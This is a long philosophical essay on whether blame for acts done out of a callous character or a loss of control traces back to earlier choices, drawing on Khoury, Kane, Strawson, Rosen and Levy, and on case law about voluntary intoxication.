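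Timpe proposes that how much attention a person should give a possible outcome depends on how bad it would be as well as how probable it is. He imagines two equally skilled jugglers in a busy train station. Alvin juggles expensive watches borrowed from passers-by, and Bertha juggles glass vials of mustard gas. They are equally likely to drop something, but Bertha ought to pay more attention to that risk. Timpe applies the same reasoning to character. If one pattern of behaviour carries a 5 per cent risk of making someone careless about publication deadlines, and another carries the same risk of making him abuse children, he should think much harder about the risk of abuse.

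The high stakes of shaping one's character partly make up for the long gap between a choice and the acts that flow from it, because they give people reason to look further ahead than usual. But high stakes affect what people ought to think about, not how much they can foresee, so a fifteen-year-old is no better at imagining middle age when more depends on it.

Timpe's full condition gives three ways to satisfy the epistemic requirement. First, a person may have a reasonable belief, when she acts, about whether the act is right or wrong. Second, she may have had such a belief earlier, along with a reasonable belief that what she was then freely doing might lead to the act, as it later did. Third, she may be blamelessly ignorant but would have done the same thing if she had known. In the first two cases, the belief need not be conscious, and blameworthy ignorance can take its place.

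The last option comes from Thomas Aquinas. In Timpe's version of Aquinas's example, Tamler is planning to kill his enemy Dan. He goes to the woods to practise archery and shoots at what he takes to be a deer, but is actually Dan. According to Timpe, Tamler's ignorance doesn't excuse him, because he would still have shot if he had known it was Dan.

Timpe argues that Jeff satisfies the condition whether or not he would have dropped his plan as a boy if someone had told him where it would lead. If he would have gone ahead, his ignorance made no difference and is no excuse. If he would have stopped, he still knew that treating people rudely was wrong, and he could reasonably have believed that becoming a jerk might lead him to do it.

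Timpe's answer for the boy who would have stopped is much the same as Fischer and Tognazzini's reply, and it needs the same broad description. His answer for the boy who would have gone ahead is new, but it makes foresight irrelevant. Such a boy could be to blame for an outcome that nobody could have foreseen, because he wouldn't have cared. The blame rests on his indifference, which would have been the same if no harm had ever followed. Applying this option also means guessing what a fifteen-year-old would have done with knowledge he had no means of getting.

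Timpe raises the worry that his own condition may be circular. If people are to blame for their ignorance only when it traces back to an earlier fault, then the condition presupposes tracing. He suggests instead that a person is culpably ignorant of something only if most people in relevantly similar circumstances would have known it. The result then depends largely on who counts as being in similar circumstances. Most recruits who trained with Boyd may not have noticed what the training was doing to them, while most outside observers would have seen it at once.

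### Becoming callous without deciding to

Jeff decided to become a jerk, and Fischer and Tognazzini's reply depends on that decision. Shabo objects that people often become callous without deciding to. His character Greg the Greedy must write a report recommending which of his company's 1,200 jobs to eliminate. Greg expects a bonus, and he recommends even more cuts than his superiors hoped for, on the off chance that this will make the bonus slightly larger. His greed alone would leave him directly to blame, but he might be excused because he has become unable to identify with the needs of people he regards as his inferiors. He knows that the report will affect many people but doesn't see this as relevant.

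Greg became like this gradually. In seventh grade, insecure and new to his school, he picked up the popular children's disdainful looks and snide remarks without deciding to. He and his friends later dropped the manner, but unlike them, he kept dividing the world into big shots and nobodies without knowing it. At his first real job, his superiors were polished and measured success by money, and he copied them too.

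Shabo goes through twelve points in this history and finds none at which Greg should have seen the risk that he would some day impose needless hardship on people because he looked down on them. The points include the first time he was obnoxious to an "uncool" classmate, the first time he shrugged off the fact that his victims minded, and the stage in college when he toned himself down because he seemed immature. At most, Greg might have guessed that he would turn out insensitive and unpleasant to work for. His classmates could easily have pictured him as an obnoxious adult, but not as one indifferent to other people's most important needs.

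Shabo nevertheless thinks that Greg is to blame, because blame can pass from one stage of a life to the next. As a schoolboy, Greg could see that his remarks were unwelcome, but he ignored this. He is therefore to blame for being less sensitive a few years later, and for the trouble he then had noticing further warning signs. Because he neglected those signs too, he is to blame for what he finally became, and so for the lost jobs, including six that even his superiors hesitated to cut. At each stage he could roughly foresee how he would change next, though he could never foresee the combined result of these changes.

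To support this, Shabo introduces Greg\*, who has almost the same history but meets several people who look down on his smugness. They prompt him to think about how he comes across, so he never quite loses the ability to take his inferiors' interests into account. He needs extra inducements before he recommends the same cuts. Greg\* is directly to blame for the cuts, and Shabo argues that he is also to blame for having become so callous. If so, it is hard to see why Greg, with a very similar history, wouldn't be to blame for his. Anyone who disagrees has to say at what point blame stops carrying forward.

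There are two reasons to doubt this argument. Greg\* plainly deserves blame for the cuts, and this may make us too ready to blame him for his callousness as well. Blame could also diminish gradually from one stage to the next, rather than stop at a particular stage. Greg's earlier faults were small, such as a sneer or ignoring a friend's hint, and they may not add up to full blame for putting six people out of work. Shabo leaves room for this when he allows that Greg may deserve less blame than if he could have foreseen the outcome.

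Shabo would keep the foresight requirement, since it explains why the driver with the spiked tea is innocent, but limit it to outcomes that have a pivotal time in their history. Roughly, a time is pivotal if the person then does the kind of thing that carries a recognisable risk of leaving her no reasonable opportunity to avoid the outcome. Swallowing an intoxicant qualifies, even if done unknowingly, but sneering at a classmate does not. If there is a pivotal time, the person is to blame only if she could reasonably have foreseen the outcome then. If there isn't, as Shabo thinks is typical when people shape their characters over many years, she can be to blame for an outcome she could never have foreseen. Even Jeff's decision at fifteen is not pivotal on this account, because he had many later chances to change course.

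Under the proposal, someone who made one major choice can plead that she couldn't have foreseen the result, but, oddly, someone who made many small choices can't. Shabo could say that the second person had many chances to stop, but those chances help little if she has no idea that anything is wrong. He therefore also requires that others could expect her to have some awareness of the qualities she was developing and to see that she had reason to change. So foresight still matters when people shape their characters, but they only have to be able to foresee the next stage of their development rather than the eventual act.

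If the three officers lacked control at the desk, this version of tracing supports different verdicts on them. It fits Ames best, because she chose the hard officers as her models, came to treat travellers as they did, and passed up years of chances to stop. Boyd is more like Greg, since he never decided to become hard. His blame for the officer he became depends on whether he could tell, during training, that he was ceasing to look at people's faces, and on how free he was to resist. If he could have done both, he bears some blame, though probably less than Ames. Tracing Cole's responsibility would have to lead back to something he did after childhood, and by then he would have needed to notice a fault in the only way of treating strangers that had ever seemed right to him.

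## The case against tracing: blame belongs to the earlier act

Some philosophers think tracing is unnecessary. If Max really is too drunk to control what he does at the wheel, they see no need to blame him for it, because he is already to blame for getting that drunk when he could see the danger. The same reasoning applies to dispositions. If Ames can no longer respond to a stranger's humiliation, she is to blame for the years she spent making herself hard, and what she does at the desk adds nothing to that blame. She would deserve just as much blame if she had hardened herself in the same way but happened to spend that morning in a back office.

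Khoury gives an uncompromising argument for this view of the drunk driver in *Moral Responsibility and Quality of Will* (2011) and again in *Responsibility, Tracing, and Consequences* (2012). He holds a present-state view on which responsibility depends on the person's motives, what she believed she was doing and what she ought to have believed. The driver, Max, looks like a counterexample because people blame him for a death he caused when he could not form the relevant attitudes. If Khoury can explain that blame without tracing, historical views lose one of the arguments in their favor.

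### Ernie and Bert

Khoury doubts that drunk drivers make a good test, partly because, like Husak, he suspects that most of them keep some control. If one drunk driver aimed at a child and another hit her by accident, the first would seem more to blame, which suggests that drink had not removed all his control. It is also unclear how far back to trace the blame. At the first drink the driver has plenty of control but little reason to expect a death, and by the fifth he may have good reason to expect one but little control.

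He therefore imagines a driver called Ernie, who knowingly takes a pill that will make him euphoric and then, a couple of hours later, send him into a deep sleep. The pill leaves his judgement intact until he falls asleep. Ernie enjoys the party and sets off for home, unreasonably confident that he will get there in time. He falls asleep at the wheel, and after a few minutes the car veers into a playground and runs over a child. The same happens to Bert, except that someone slipped the pill into his drink without his knowledge.

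Ernie and Bert were both asleep when the child died, but only Ernie is to blame. Philosophers who accept tracing say that Ernie is to blame for the death because of what he did while awake. Khoury replies that how much blame Ernie deserves depends only on the facts that he drove in full control of himself and that he should have expected to fall asleep. In Khoury's view, Ernie deserves as much blame as people thought, but for the driving rather than the death.

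His argument has three steps:

1. If something is not what makes a person blameworthy, the person cannot be blameworthy for it.
2. The consequences of people's acts are not what makes them blameworthy.
3. Therefore nobody can be blameworthy for the consequences of their acts.

In support of the second step, Khoury points out that blame and consequences can vary independently. In Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*, a boy at a military school wipes out an alien species in what he takes to be a simulated battle. If he had good reason to think it was a game, he is not to blame for genocide. But if he reasonably believed the battle was real and destroyed their planet anyway, and it was only a game, Khoury thinks he would be as much to blame as if the aliens had died.

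Consequences still matter to Khoury as evidence. Suppose a wedding guest fires a pistol at the ceiling, and the ricochet kills the bride. Her death suggests that the guest was careless with other people's lives. If we then learn that an usher gave him the gun and told him it held only blanks, we may decide that he wasn't careless, even though the outcome is the same.

Khoury says that the first step has "the ring of analyticity", meaning that it seems true by definition, but some philosophers reject it. Michael Zimmerman thinks that a successful murderer and one whose bullet hits a passing bird are equally to blame, but that only the successful one is to blame for a death. Others reject the second step and hold that a death does increase the blame. They accept resultant moral luck, the view that luck in how an act turns out can affect a person's responsibility. Khoury suggests that people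 are drawn to this view because they rarely know exactly how careless anyone was. A driver who kills a child was certainly careless enough to kill, but we can still suppose that a driver who got home safely would have swerved to avoid a child. That may explain part of the difference in people's reactions, but some would probably still blame the first driver more even if they knew that both had been equally careless.

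### Recklessness and negligence

Matt King's *Traction Without Tracing* (2014) makes a case against tracing that does not depend on rejecting responsibility for consequences. As Murray sets out the argument, every case that seems to need tracing is a case of either recklessness or negligence. A hiker who throws a large rock off a cliff is reckless if she knows it might hit someone, and negligent if there is such a risk and it doesn't occur to her, though it should.

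If Max knew while he was drinking that he might end up driving, he was reckless. People are responsible for reckless conduct and its foreseeable results, so we can blame him for drinking and for the death that followed without tracing. Negligence is harder to explain. In Murray's example, Pete never thinks about the risk and later crashes while too drunk to have any control. We might trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink, but he was unaware of the risk then too, so we would need a still earlier point, and so on without end. King adds that if we could explain Pete's responsibility for a decision made in ignorance, we could apply the same explanation directly to the crash.

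Murray replies that Pete is unaware in a different way at the bar than on the road, because at the bar he could have thought about the risk but didn't, and on the road he no longer could. His unused ability explains why he is responsible for the decision to drink. He lacks that ability when he crashes, so Murray thinks we still need tracing to explain how his responsibility for the decision extends to the crash.

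This seems to stop the regress, but King could treat the crash as a foreseeable result of Pete's negligent drinking, just as he treats the death Max causes as a result of reckless drinking. Murray would then need to show that Pete is responsible for the crash in some further way. But King argued in an earlier paper that negligent people are not responsible for the harm they produce, so it is unclear how much blame he can assign to Pete.

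Negligence matters here because most people, like Boyd, form their dispositions without thinking about the risks. Murray also discusses a ship's captain who knows her route so well that she slips into a daydream and hits rocks. She never decided to daydream. Murray suggests that she may have become overconfident and so given the task too little attention, which is a common way for good habits to fail.

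### Odysseus and the surgery patient

If King's argument works, tracing is unnecessary. Agule argues that tracing also leads us to blame the innocent. He distinguishes responsibility for something as an act from responsibility for it as a consequence. Without tracing, Max is responsible for his drinking as an act, and for his driving and the child's death as consequences of the drinking. Tracing makes him responsible for the driving as an act too, and for the death as a consequence of the driving.

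Agule thinks the addition matters because only a wrongful act can turn a blameless person into a blameworthy one. A surgeon may perform a justified operation competently and still lose the patient. She could foresee that this might happen, and she may owe the family something, but nobody should resent her for it. If she had performed an operation she should never have attempted, she would be to blame even if the patient recovered. Unlike Khoury, Agule allows that bad consequences may make someone who is already at fault more blameworthy.

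Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He gave up control on purpose and, as Homer tells it, for a good enough reason. Derek Parfit described a parent who does something similar. An armed robber threatens to kill her children unless she opens a safe, so she takes a drug that makes her too irrational for threats to work. In Agule's version, the robber leaves, but the parent purposely harms her children before the drug wears off. In his everyday example, a patient who is still heavily drugged after a necessary operation insults the nurses.

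The parent and the patient both meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions for tracing. They had their full faculties when they accepted the drug, and they could foresee that they might behave badly under its influence. Tracing therefore makes them responsible for acting wrongly and so, on Agule's assumptions, blameworthy. But the parent could fairly ask what she should have done instead. Agule thinks that she is unlucky, and that she should feel regret and try to make amends but doesn't deserve resentment or punishment.

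Philosophers who accept tracing could restrict it to people who were at fault for losing control. Agule answers that tracing would then add nothing, since we could already blame those people for the earlier fault and its consequences. Philosophers who accept tracing could instead deny that responsibility for a wrongful act always brings blame. Fischer has drawn this kind of distinction between responsibility and blame, but they would then have to find some other difference that tracing makes.

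People can also have good reasons for acquiring a disposition that later does harm. Suppose a fourth officer, Dunn, spent two years on a team that opened lorries in which migrants had suffocated. To keep working, she taught herself not to react to distress, knowing that she might carry the habit into other jobs. If she now humiliates a traveller and can't see what is wrong with it, Agule's argument suggests that she is unlucky. But hardness doesn't wear off by the next morning as an anaesthetic does, so Dunn has had time to notice how she treats people. If she could have done something about it and didn't, that neglect is a separate fault.

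### Self-induced intoxication in the criminal law

In June 1954, Elie Joseph Arsenault shot and killed Harriet Hinckley after a drinking binge of several days. The two had shared 11 pints of liquor, along with barbiturates, and Arsenault remembered little of it, not even his confession. In *State v. Arsenault* (1956), the Maine court refused to extend the insanity defence to voluntary intoxication in a murder case. The judges feared this would open a "broad, easy turnpike for escape", since a murderer would need only a revolver in one hand and a quart of liquor in the other.

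The Model Penal Code, an advisory text for American legislatures and courts, makes a similar distinction. Agule describes section 2.08(4) as giving defendants a defence if intoxication interfered with their capacity to recognise or act on the relevant reasons, unless they brought the intoxication on themselves. Defendants who did so can still argue that they were too drunk to form the intention a particular crime requires. Someone who breaks into a building but is too drunk to intend any further crime there is not guilty of burglary, though he may be guilty of trespass. The decision in *State v. Altimus* (1976), the Minnesota case about the hit-and-run driver and his medicine, depended partly on foresight.

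These rules fit tracing better than they fit its rivals. The defendant is charged with the killing or the hit-and-run, not with drinking or taking the medicine, and the court looks back only to decide whether he keeps his excuse. *Altimus* fits especially well because it makes the excuse depend on what the driver could have known. The rule in *Arsenault* is harsher than tracing, since voluntary drinking defeats the defence even if the drinker could not have foreseen any violence.

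Canada has moved from the harsher kind of rule towards the milder one. *Transferred Culpability and the Problem of Voluntary Intoxication* (Tiffany 2025) describes how Parliament reacted to the case of Henri Daviault, who sexually assaulted a woman after drinking so much that, according to a pharmacologist, he might have been unaware of what he was doing. The Supreme Court ruled that he could use extreme intoxication as a defence. After a public outcry, Parliament barred the defence by adding section 33.1 to the Criminal Code, which in effect let courts substitute the intention to get drunk for the intention to commit the assault. The Supreme Court unanimously struck the section down in 2022, and Parliament replaced it with a version that requires the danger to have been objectively foreseeable.

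Tiffany thinks that even the new version blames people for the wrong thing. Someone who drinks to give himself the nerve to commit an assault is as bad as any other deliberate attacker, but a careless drinker who then commits an assault has only been negligent. The law can still convict the careless drinker of an intentional crime. Tiffany would create a separate offence of dangerous intoxication and treat the assault as harm that results from it. The example also shows a gap in Agule's argument. Even if philosophers restricted tracing to people who were at fault for losing control, it could still lead us to blame a negligent drinker as an intentional attacker, so restricted tracing would make a difference, but one that doesn't support it.

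The law's fit with tracing is weak evidence that tracing is right, because judges consider more than what people deserve. The Maine judges, for example, worried that defendants would lie about how drunk they had been. Their example of the murderer with the revolver doesn't count against critics of tracing either, since he plans to kill before he takes a drink.

### Whether ordinary judgements survive

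Flummer defends tracing, arguing that neither Khoury nor King shows that a successful theory of responsibility can do without it. Rolffs (2023), in *Resultant moral luck and the scope of moral responsibility*, attacks the idea on which Khoury's case against tracing depends, though he doesn't set out to defend tracing. His main target is a later paper (2018) in which Khoury concludes that people are responsible only for their "willings", the mental part of what they do.

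Rolffs imagines an assassin, Marry, who shoots Fred dead. Harry fires in the same way, but a bird stops his bullet. Larry is a brain in a vat who only has the illusion of shooting Fred. Khoury holds that all three are responsible for the same things, and since Harry and Larry are not responsible for Fred's death, Marry isn't either. Rolffs objects that this makes an enormous number of ordinary judgements false and leaves Khoury no obvious way to explain why Marry, and not Larry, should turn herself in for murder and pay for the funeral. People whose houses burn down also want to know whether the cause was a natural calamity, an accident or arson, which is partly a question about whether anyone is responsible for the fire.

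Khoury's answer would preserve many of these judgements. He argues that Marry's killing Fred is the same event as her willing to kill him, under another description. Since she is responsible for the willing, she is responsible for the killing, even if she is not responsible for the death. But suppose the shot also gives a fatal heart attack to a neighbour Marry knows nothing about. Her causing the heart attack would be that same event too. Rolffs thinks it plainly false that she is responsible for causing it, so whether a person is responsible for an event seems to depend on how we describe the event.

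Rolffs proposes an internal kind of responsibility for willings and an external kind for acts and their outcomes. Luck can affect only the external kind. This would let him agree that Marry and Larry are equally to blame for what they willed while holding only Marry responsible for a death. His objection seriously weakens Khoury's third step, but it doesn't save tracing, because Agule and King can say that Max is responsible for the child's death as a consequence of his drinking, which preserves most of what people ordinarily say about him.

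### Whether a cruel act is only evidence

Ernie's crash is a poor model for what Ames does at the desk, because Ernie is asleep, while Ames is awake, hears the traveller's questions and ignores them. Khoury defines a consequence as an event described without reference to what was in the agent's mind when acting. A heap of clothes on a counter fits that definition, but treating a traveller with contempt does not, because that description includes her attitude. On Khoury's theory, then, Ames can be directly to blame for her contempt that morning, and his argument against tracing doesn't imply that her cruelty is only evidence of an earlier fault.

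Critics of tracing who also require control at the time of the act are in a different position. Tiffany accepts that if Jeff the Jerk really couldn't respond to his employees' feelings, then his treatment of them was morally equivalent to a machine's malfunction. Jeff would be to blame only for what he did at fifteen, which was to form a silly plan to impress girls. That plan showed far less ill will than the firings did. Blaming him only as much as the plan deserves seems too lenient, but if we trace the firings back to the plan and blame him for their full cruelty, we blame the boy for a malice he didn't yet have. Tiffany points out that Jeff seems to owe those employees an apology for how he treated them, and that apologizing for his generally rude manner wouldn't be enough. To justify blaming him for the full cruelty of the firings, we would have to say either that he had more control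 at the meeting than Vargas supposed or that people can deserve blame for cruelty they can't control.

A cruel act isn't very good evidence of an earlier fault. Ames, Boyd and Cole do the same thing to the traveller, and someone watching could tell that all three are callous, but not how each became so. Anyone who puts all the blame on earlier acts has to look for those acts separately, and in Cole's case there may be none.

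## The demand for a first free or knowing choice

Some philosophers trace blame for an act back to an earlier choice, and their critics blame the person only for the earlier choice. Both sides need a choice for which the person was directly responsible, but earlier choices flow from dispositions too. Ames copied the hard officers because she badly wanted promotion and didn't much mind how it would harm strangers. If she is responsible for her hardness only because of what she did earlier, we must also ask whether she is responsible for her ambition, and for whatever made her ambitious. The search must end somewhere, and philosophers have proposed ending it either at a choice that the person's existing character did not settle or at a choice that the person made knowing it was wrong.

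### The Basic Argument

Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that the search can never succeed. His "Basic Argument" runs roughly as follows:

1. When a person acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is mentally.
2. To be truly responsible for what she does, she must therefore be truly responsible for how she is mentally, at least in certain respects.
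3. To be truly responsible for that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in becoming so.
4. She could make such a choice only if she already had some principles of choice, such as preferences, values or ideals.
5. She must be truly responsible for those principles as well, so she must have chosen them too.
6. That choice needed still earlier principles, and so on without end.
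7. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

Suppose Ames had decided at nineteen to put her career before her gentleness. She would have based this decision on what she already cared about, and tracing those concerns back a few more steps leads to a small child who wasn't responsible for her temperament or her parents. If a random event in her brain had altered her values along the way, she wouldn't be responsible for that either. Strawson therefore thinks it makes no difference whether determinism is true.

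In a later essay, *The Bounds of Freedom*, Strawson accepts that people can try to change themselves and succeed. But he argues that what they try to become, the steps they take and how far they get all depend on how they already were. He sets habitual acts aside because he thinks they raise no fundamentally different questions. If Ames isn't responsible for deciding to become hard, tracing can't make her responsible for what she later does out of habit.

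Strawson says a person has "true" responsibility if it at least makes sense to suppose that eternal torment in hell or eternal bliss in heaven could be a just return for what she did. He thinks most people, religious or not, believe they have this kind of responsibility. In his example, someone on her way to buy a cake with her last ten-pound note meets a person collecting for Oxfam, and it seems to her that what she does next is entirely up to her.

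Most of Strawson's opponents reject step 2. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for uncompelled acts even if they had no say in how they became the way they are. Step 3 also looks too strong, since Greg, in Shabo's example, became callous without ever choosing to. But weakening step 3 would not stop the regress, because the small unplanned acts that shaped Greg also came from the way he was at the time.

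### Kane's torn choices

In *Libertarianism*, Kane (2009) accepts something close to step 2 and tries to stop the regress later. He holds that a person is ultimately responsible for an act only if she is responsible for anything that is a sufficient reason, cause or motive for it. He agrees that this leads to an impossible regress unless some acts in her life had no sufficient cause or motive. He calls these "self-forming actions".

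Kane thinks self-forming actions happen when people are torn between competing visions of what to do or become. His main example is a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She is torn between stopping to get help, out of conscience, and going on, out of ambition. Kane suggests that such conflicts create enough chaos in the brain for tiny undetermined events among the neurons to affect the outcome. Whichever she does, she acts for her own reasons. But neither set of reasons was sufficient to settle her choice, so there is no sufficient motive for which she must also have been responsible.

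Kane disagrees with Strawson about the regress. Strawson requires people to be responsible for the values that guided their choice, while Kane requires this only when those values were enough to determine the choice.

Kane thinks that a free act can be determined. He distinguishes merely voluntary, uncoerced acts, which could exist in a determined world, from acts people do "of their own free will", meaning a will they helped to form. Luther's refusal to recant could be free in the second sense, provided that some of the earlier choices behind it were undetermined. *Indirectly Free Actions, Libertarianism, and Resultant Moral Luck* (2020) remarks that libertarians have, surprisingly, not developed a full account of how such an act inherits its freedom from earlier ones.

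Such an account would have to address the problems about foresight that Vargas raised. A young man who is torn about whether to become a monk can hardly foresee that he will one day defy an emperor. The account would also have to specify how much of a person's character must come from torn choices. Ames may have been torn when she decided to copy her colleagues, and Boyd when he thought of quitting. If Cole was never torn about how to treat strangers, or about anything else that shaped his hardness, then on Kane's theory he empties the suitcase voluntarily but is not ultimately responsible for doing so.

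### The luck objection

Strawson asks how an undetermined event could help to make anyone responsible. If a person's efforts improve her character, but their outcome was partly random, she may have been lucky. If two businesswomen are exactly alike up to the moment of choice, and one turns back to help while the other walks on, nothing about either of them explains the difference.

Kane replies that chance can hinder an effort without taking away responsibility for its success. In his example, a husband arguing with his wife swings his arm down on her favourite glass table, meaning to break it. Because of undetermined events in his nerves, he might not hit it hard enough. If the table breaks, he can't excuse himself by saying that chance did it. Kane also imagines three assassins whose chances of killing a prime minister are 50, 80 and 100 per cent. If all three succeed, they are equally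 guilty, although they had different degrees of control.

Kane thinks the businesswoman is making two efforts at once, one to help and one to get to her meeting. Each effort obstructs the other and is the source of the undetermined "noise" that might defeat it. Whichever effort succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do.

The examples show that people can be responsible for results that were partly up to chance. But the husband and the assassins each had a single aim, and we would blame them for trying even if they had failed. The two businesswomen made the same pair of efforts, so if one deserves blame and the other praise, it is because of which effort succeeded. Khoury, who thinks that luck in how things turn out never affects blame, would say that they deserve the same. Kane has to let such luck matter a great deal, since torn choices are supposed to form the character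 from which people act for years afterwards. Fiorello (2025) tries to strengthen Kane's reply by combining self-forming actions with a narrative view of personal identity.

The earliest torn choices are also a problem, because a child torn between grabbing a toy and pleasing her mother hasn't chosen either desire. Kane can say that she needn't have, because neither desire was sufficient to produce her choice. She then has a part in what she becomes, but only by choosing between options that nature and her parents supplied. Strawson adds that if responsibility depends on indeterminism, nobody can know whether anyone is ever responsible, because nobody could show that determinism is false.

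### The regress of ignorance

The epistemic condition produces a separate regress, whether or not people have the kind of freedom Kane describes. A doctor orders a transfusion of the wrong blood type because she is mistaken about the patient's type. Whether she is to blame depends on whether her ignorance was her fault. Holly Smith used the term "benighting act" for the earlier act or omission that leaves someone culpably ignorant. On the standard account, the person must have known that the benighting act was wrong, because otherwise we would have to ask whether that ignorance was her fault too.

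In *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, FitzPatrick (2008) illustrates this with the doctor. If checking the chart just slipped her mind, and nothing like it had happened before, she may not be to blame. But if she knew she was forgetful and was too embarrassed to ask anyone to check her orders, we can trace the harm to a knowing fault.

Gideon Rosen extends the requirement from ignorance of facts to ignorance of morality. In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999), a set of notes for a paper, he supposes that Truman was wrong to order the bombing of Hiroshima but believed it was right, after reviewing the moral considerations as carefully as such a grave decision required. Rosen thinks Truman would not then be to blame, because he had done everything others could reasonably expect of him.

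FitzPatrick reconstructs Rosen's 2004 argument as follows. A person who does wrong either knows that he has most reason not to do it or is ignorant of this. If he knows, he acts against his own better judgement, which philosophers call clear-eyed akrasia. If he is ignorant, he is to blame only if he is responsible for an earlier failure to take proper care over his opinions. He is responsible for that failure only if he knew at the time that he ought to take more care, or if his ignorance of that was itself his fault, which leads to a still earlier failure. So all blame must go back to an episode of clear-eyed akrasia.

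Rosen extends the argument to people who know that they are doing wrong but don't care. He imagines Bonnie, who elbows a parent with two small children out of the way on a rainy afternoon and takes their taxi. She knows she has no right to it, but Rosen says she is still ignorant, because she thinks other people's rights and welfare matter much less than they do. A virus has recently rewired her brain, turning her from a decent person into a selfish one. She can reason as well as ever, and she has gone through the arguments for morality and finds them all unconvincing. Rosen concludes that she isn't to blame. He suggests that the ordinary causes of bad character are like the virus, since they too work independently of a person's will and mostly go unnoticed.

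This last point, which Rosen admits he has only asserted, is doubtful. Bonnie changed within a week and could do nothing about it, whereas most selfish people become so over years in which others complain about their behaviour. It is also doubtful that not caring is always a kind of ignorance, since someone may judge correctly that a stranger's interests matter a great deal and still be unmoved.

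If Rosen is right, however, people with settled bad values will rarely be to blame for acting on them. Ames might be to blame, if she knew in her first winter that she ought not to make herself hard. Cole has always thought his hardness right, so he may never have knowingly done wrong. In a passage that Timpe quotes, Michael Zimmerman, who had defended a similar argument in 1997, accepted that people would have to blame others for their ignorance much less often. Rosen goes further. He thinks we should suspend judgement about blame altogether, because nobody can reliably distinguish clear-eyed akrasia from cases in which the person changed his mind or lost sight of what he knew.

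FitzPatrick thinks this last step is the weakest part of the argument. Someone with high cholesterol who starts on a third big bowl of ice cream in a week often knows that he shouldn't. People feel guilty even as they act, and sometimes they admit afterwards that they knew better. Concealing an act is also evidence that the person knew it was wrong, although it isn't conclusive. Eric Poehlman, a scientist who falsified data at the University of Vermont, said in court that doing so had come to seem right to him because people in his laboratory depended on him for their salaries. If that was true, he may have hidden it only because he knew that others would disagree.

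### What people could have been expected to learn

FitzPatrick takes the rest of the argument more seriously. He applies it to Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who thinks that ruining poor families is merely aggressive business. In FitzPatrick's version, Potter learned as a boy that the ways of his equally ruthless father were good enough and that deeper reflection was for "sissies and philosophers". At every stage, Potter was already too ignorant to know that he was neglecting his duty to reflect.

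FitzPatrick proposes asking what Potter could reasonably have been expected to do to avoid or remedy his ignorance. Potter had a good general education and could understand moral views other than his own. He also lived for years in the same town as Peter and George Bailey, who showed him a better way to treat people. On FitzPatrick's account, Potter can be to blame if he failed to learn from them because he voluntarily exercised vices, for instance by arrogantly dismissing whatever George said. This holds even if Potter never knew he was failing in a duty.

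Rosen could ask whether Potter knew it was wrong to be so dismissive. If he didn't, Rosen would say this ignorance needs an explanation too. FitzPatrick can answer that what we may fairly expect of people depends on their abilities and opportunities as well as their beliefs about their duties. That seems right about someone who could have seen the force of George's objections if he had listened, but less clearly right about someone who would have listened carefully and still thought George a sentimental fool.

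In *Don't Know, Don't Kill* (2007), Alexander Guerrero discusses people who are unsure whether an act is wrong. He argues that if someone knows that she doesn't know whether a creature has significant moral status, she is to blame for killing it unless she believes that something of real moral importance compels her to. Knowing that she might be doing something terrible is enough to make her blameworthy. Boyd may have been in a similar position during training if he suspected that mocking recruits for saying sorry was wrong.

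In *Explaining Away Epistemic Skepticism*, Björnsson gives an example that shows how Rosen might reply. Vera knows that there may be a vase outside a museum door but thinks she is entitled to risk breaking it, because the museum shouldn't put fragile things there. She seems blameworthy for giving so little weight to the damage. But she is wrong about which risks she may take, just as Potter is wrong about business, so anyone who accepts the akrasia requirement must look for an earlier fault. Guerrero would have to insist that people can be to blame for taking a moral risk even when they think they are entitled to take it. His reply also doesn't show that Cole is to blame if Cole never had any doubts.

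### Whether bad people can control what they become

Levy (2002) argues in *Are We Responsible for Our Characters?* that the worse people's characters are, the less responsible they are for them. People can't simply decide to be generous, but they can try to become generous by reading inspiring stories or spending time with generous friends. Levy thinks this indirect control is enough for responsibility only if a person knows, or is to blame for not knowing, that she can change and what she ought to become. Similarly, bystanders who are physically able to perform CPR are not responsible when someone dies in front of them if nobody in their culture has heard of CPR.

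Levy compares two people who both assume the worst about everyone's motives. One is otherwise fairly decent. She may have kind friends whose judgement she trusts and who tell her she is being unfair. She may also notice that people keep behaving better than she predicted. The other is thoroughly bad. Good people avoid her, and if any of them criticise her, she thinks they are soft and naive. When someone does her a favour, she looks for a selfish motive. Levy compares character to a pair of spectacles that people look through and can't take off.

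One might object that everyone has a duty to examine their own character, just as doctors have a duty to keep up with medicine. Levy replies that people can only examine themselves by standards they already accept, so a racist who takes this duty seriously may remove his few decent impulses and become a more consistent racist. Levy therefore thinks that basically good people are responsible for failing to improve, while thoroughly bad people are not responsible for staying bad, and that neither group is responsible for the general outline of its character.

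This argument applies to fewer people than it might seem to, because hardly anyone is uniformly bad. Cole may be loyal to his friends, and he may remember how he felt when a supervisor humiliated him in front of a queue. Either would be a part of his own outlook that conflicts with how he treats travellers. By Levy's reasoning, he could then be responsible for ignoring the conflict.

Levy's argument may also excuse people for more than he intends. He says people can control their acts without controlling their characters, so they may be responsible for what they do but not for what they are. But he also holds that people are responsible for failing to bring something about only if they know its value or are to blame for not knowing. If Cole is not to blame for failing to see why a stranger's embarrassment matters, his ignorance excuses his failure to become kinder, but it also seems to excuse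 what he did with the suitcase.

Gregory Trianosky tried to base responsibility for character on something less than control. In Levy's account, Trianosky compares two generous and considerate people, Sunny and Wimpy. Wimpy would have taken on whatever values his parents taught him, while Sunny has a naturally sweet temperament that would have resisted any other upbringing. Trianosky holds Sunny responsible for his character because he played an active part in forming it. Levy objects that a small child is kind because he enjoys it, before he can understand the moral reasons for kindness. He adds that, by the same reasoning, a child with a naturally cruel temperament would be responsible for becoming cruel.

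### Changing oneself without creating oneself

A more moderate reply is that responsibility for character requires only that people could change some of it. Randolph Clarke, Fischer and Michele Moody-Adams have defended versions of this reply. Fischer points out that people can't act unless the sun keeps shining, which nobody controls, but they still control what they do. Ames did not choose her ambition or her early mildness, but she used her ambition to get rid of her mildness. She could be responsible for that change without being responsible for the traits she started with.

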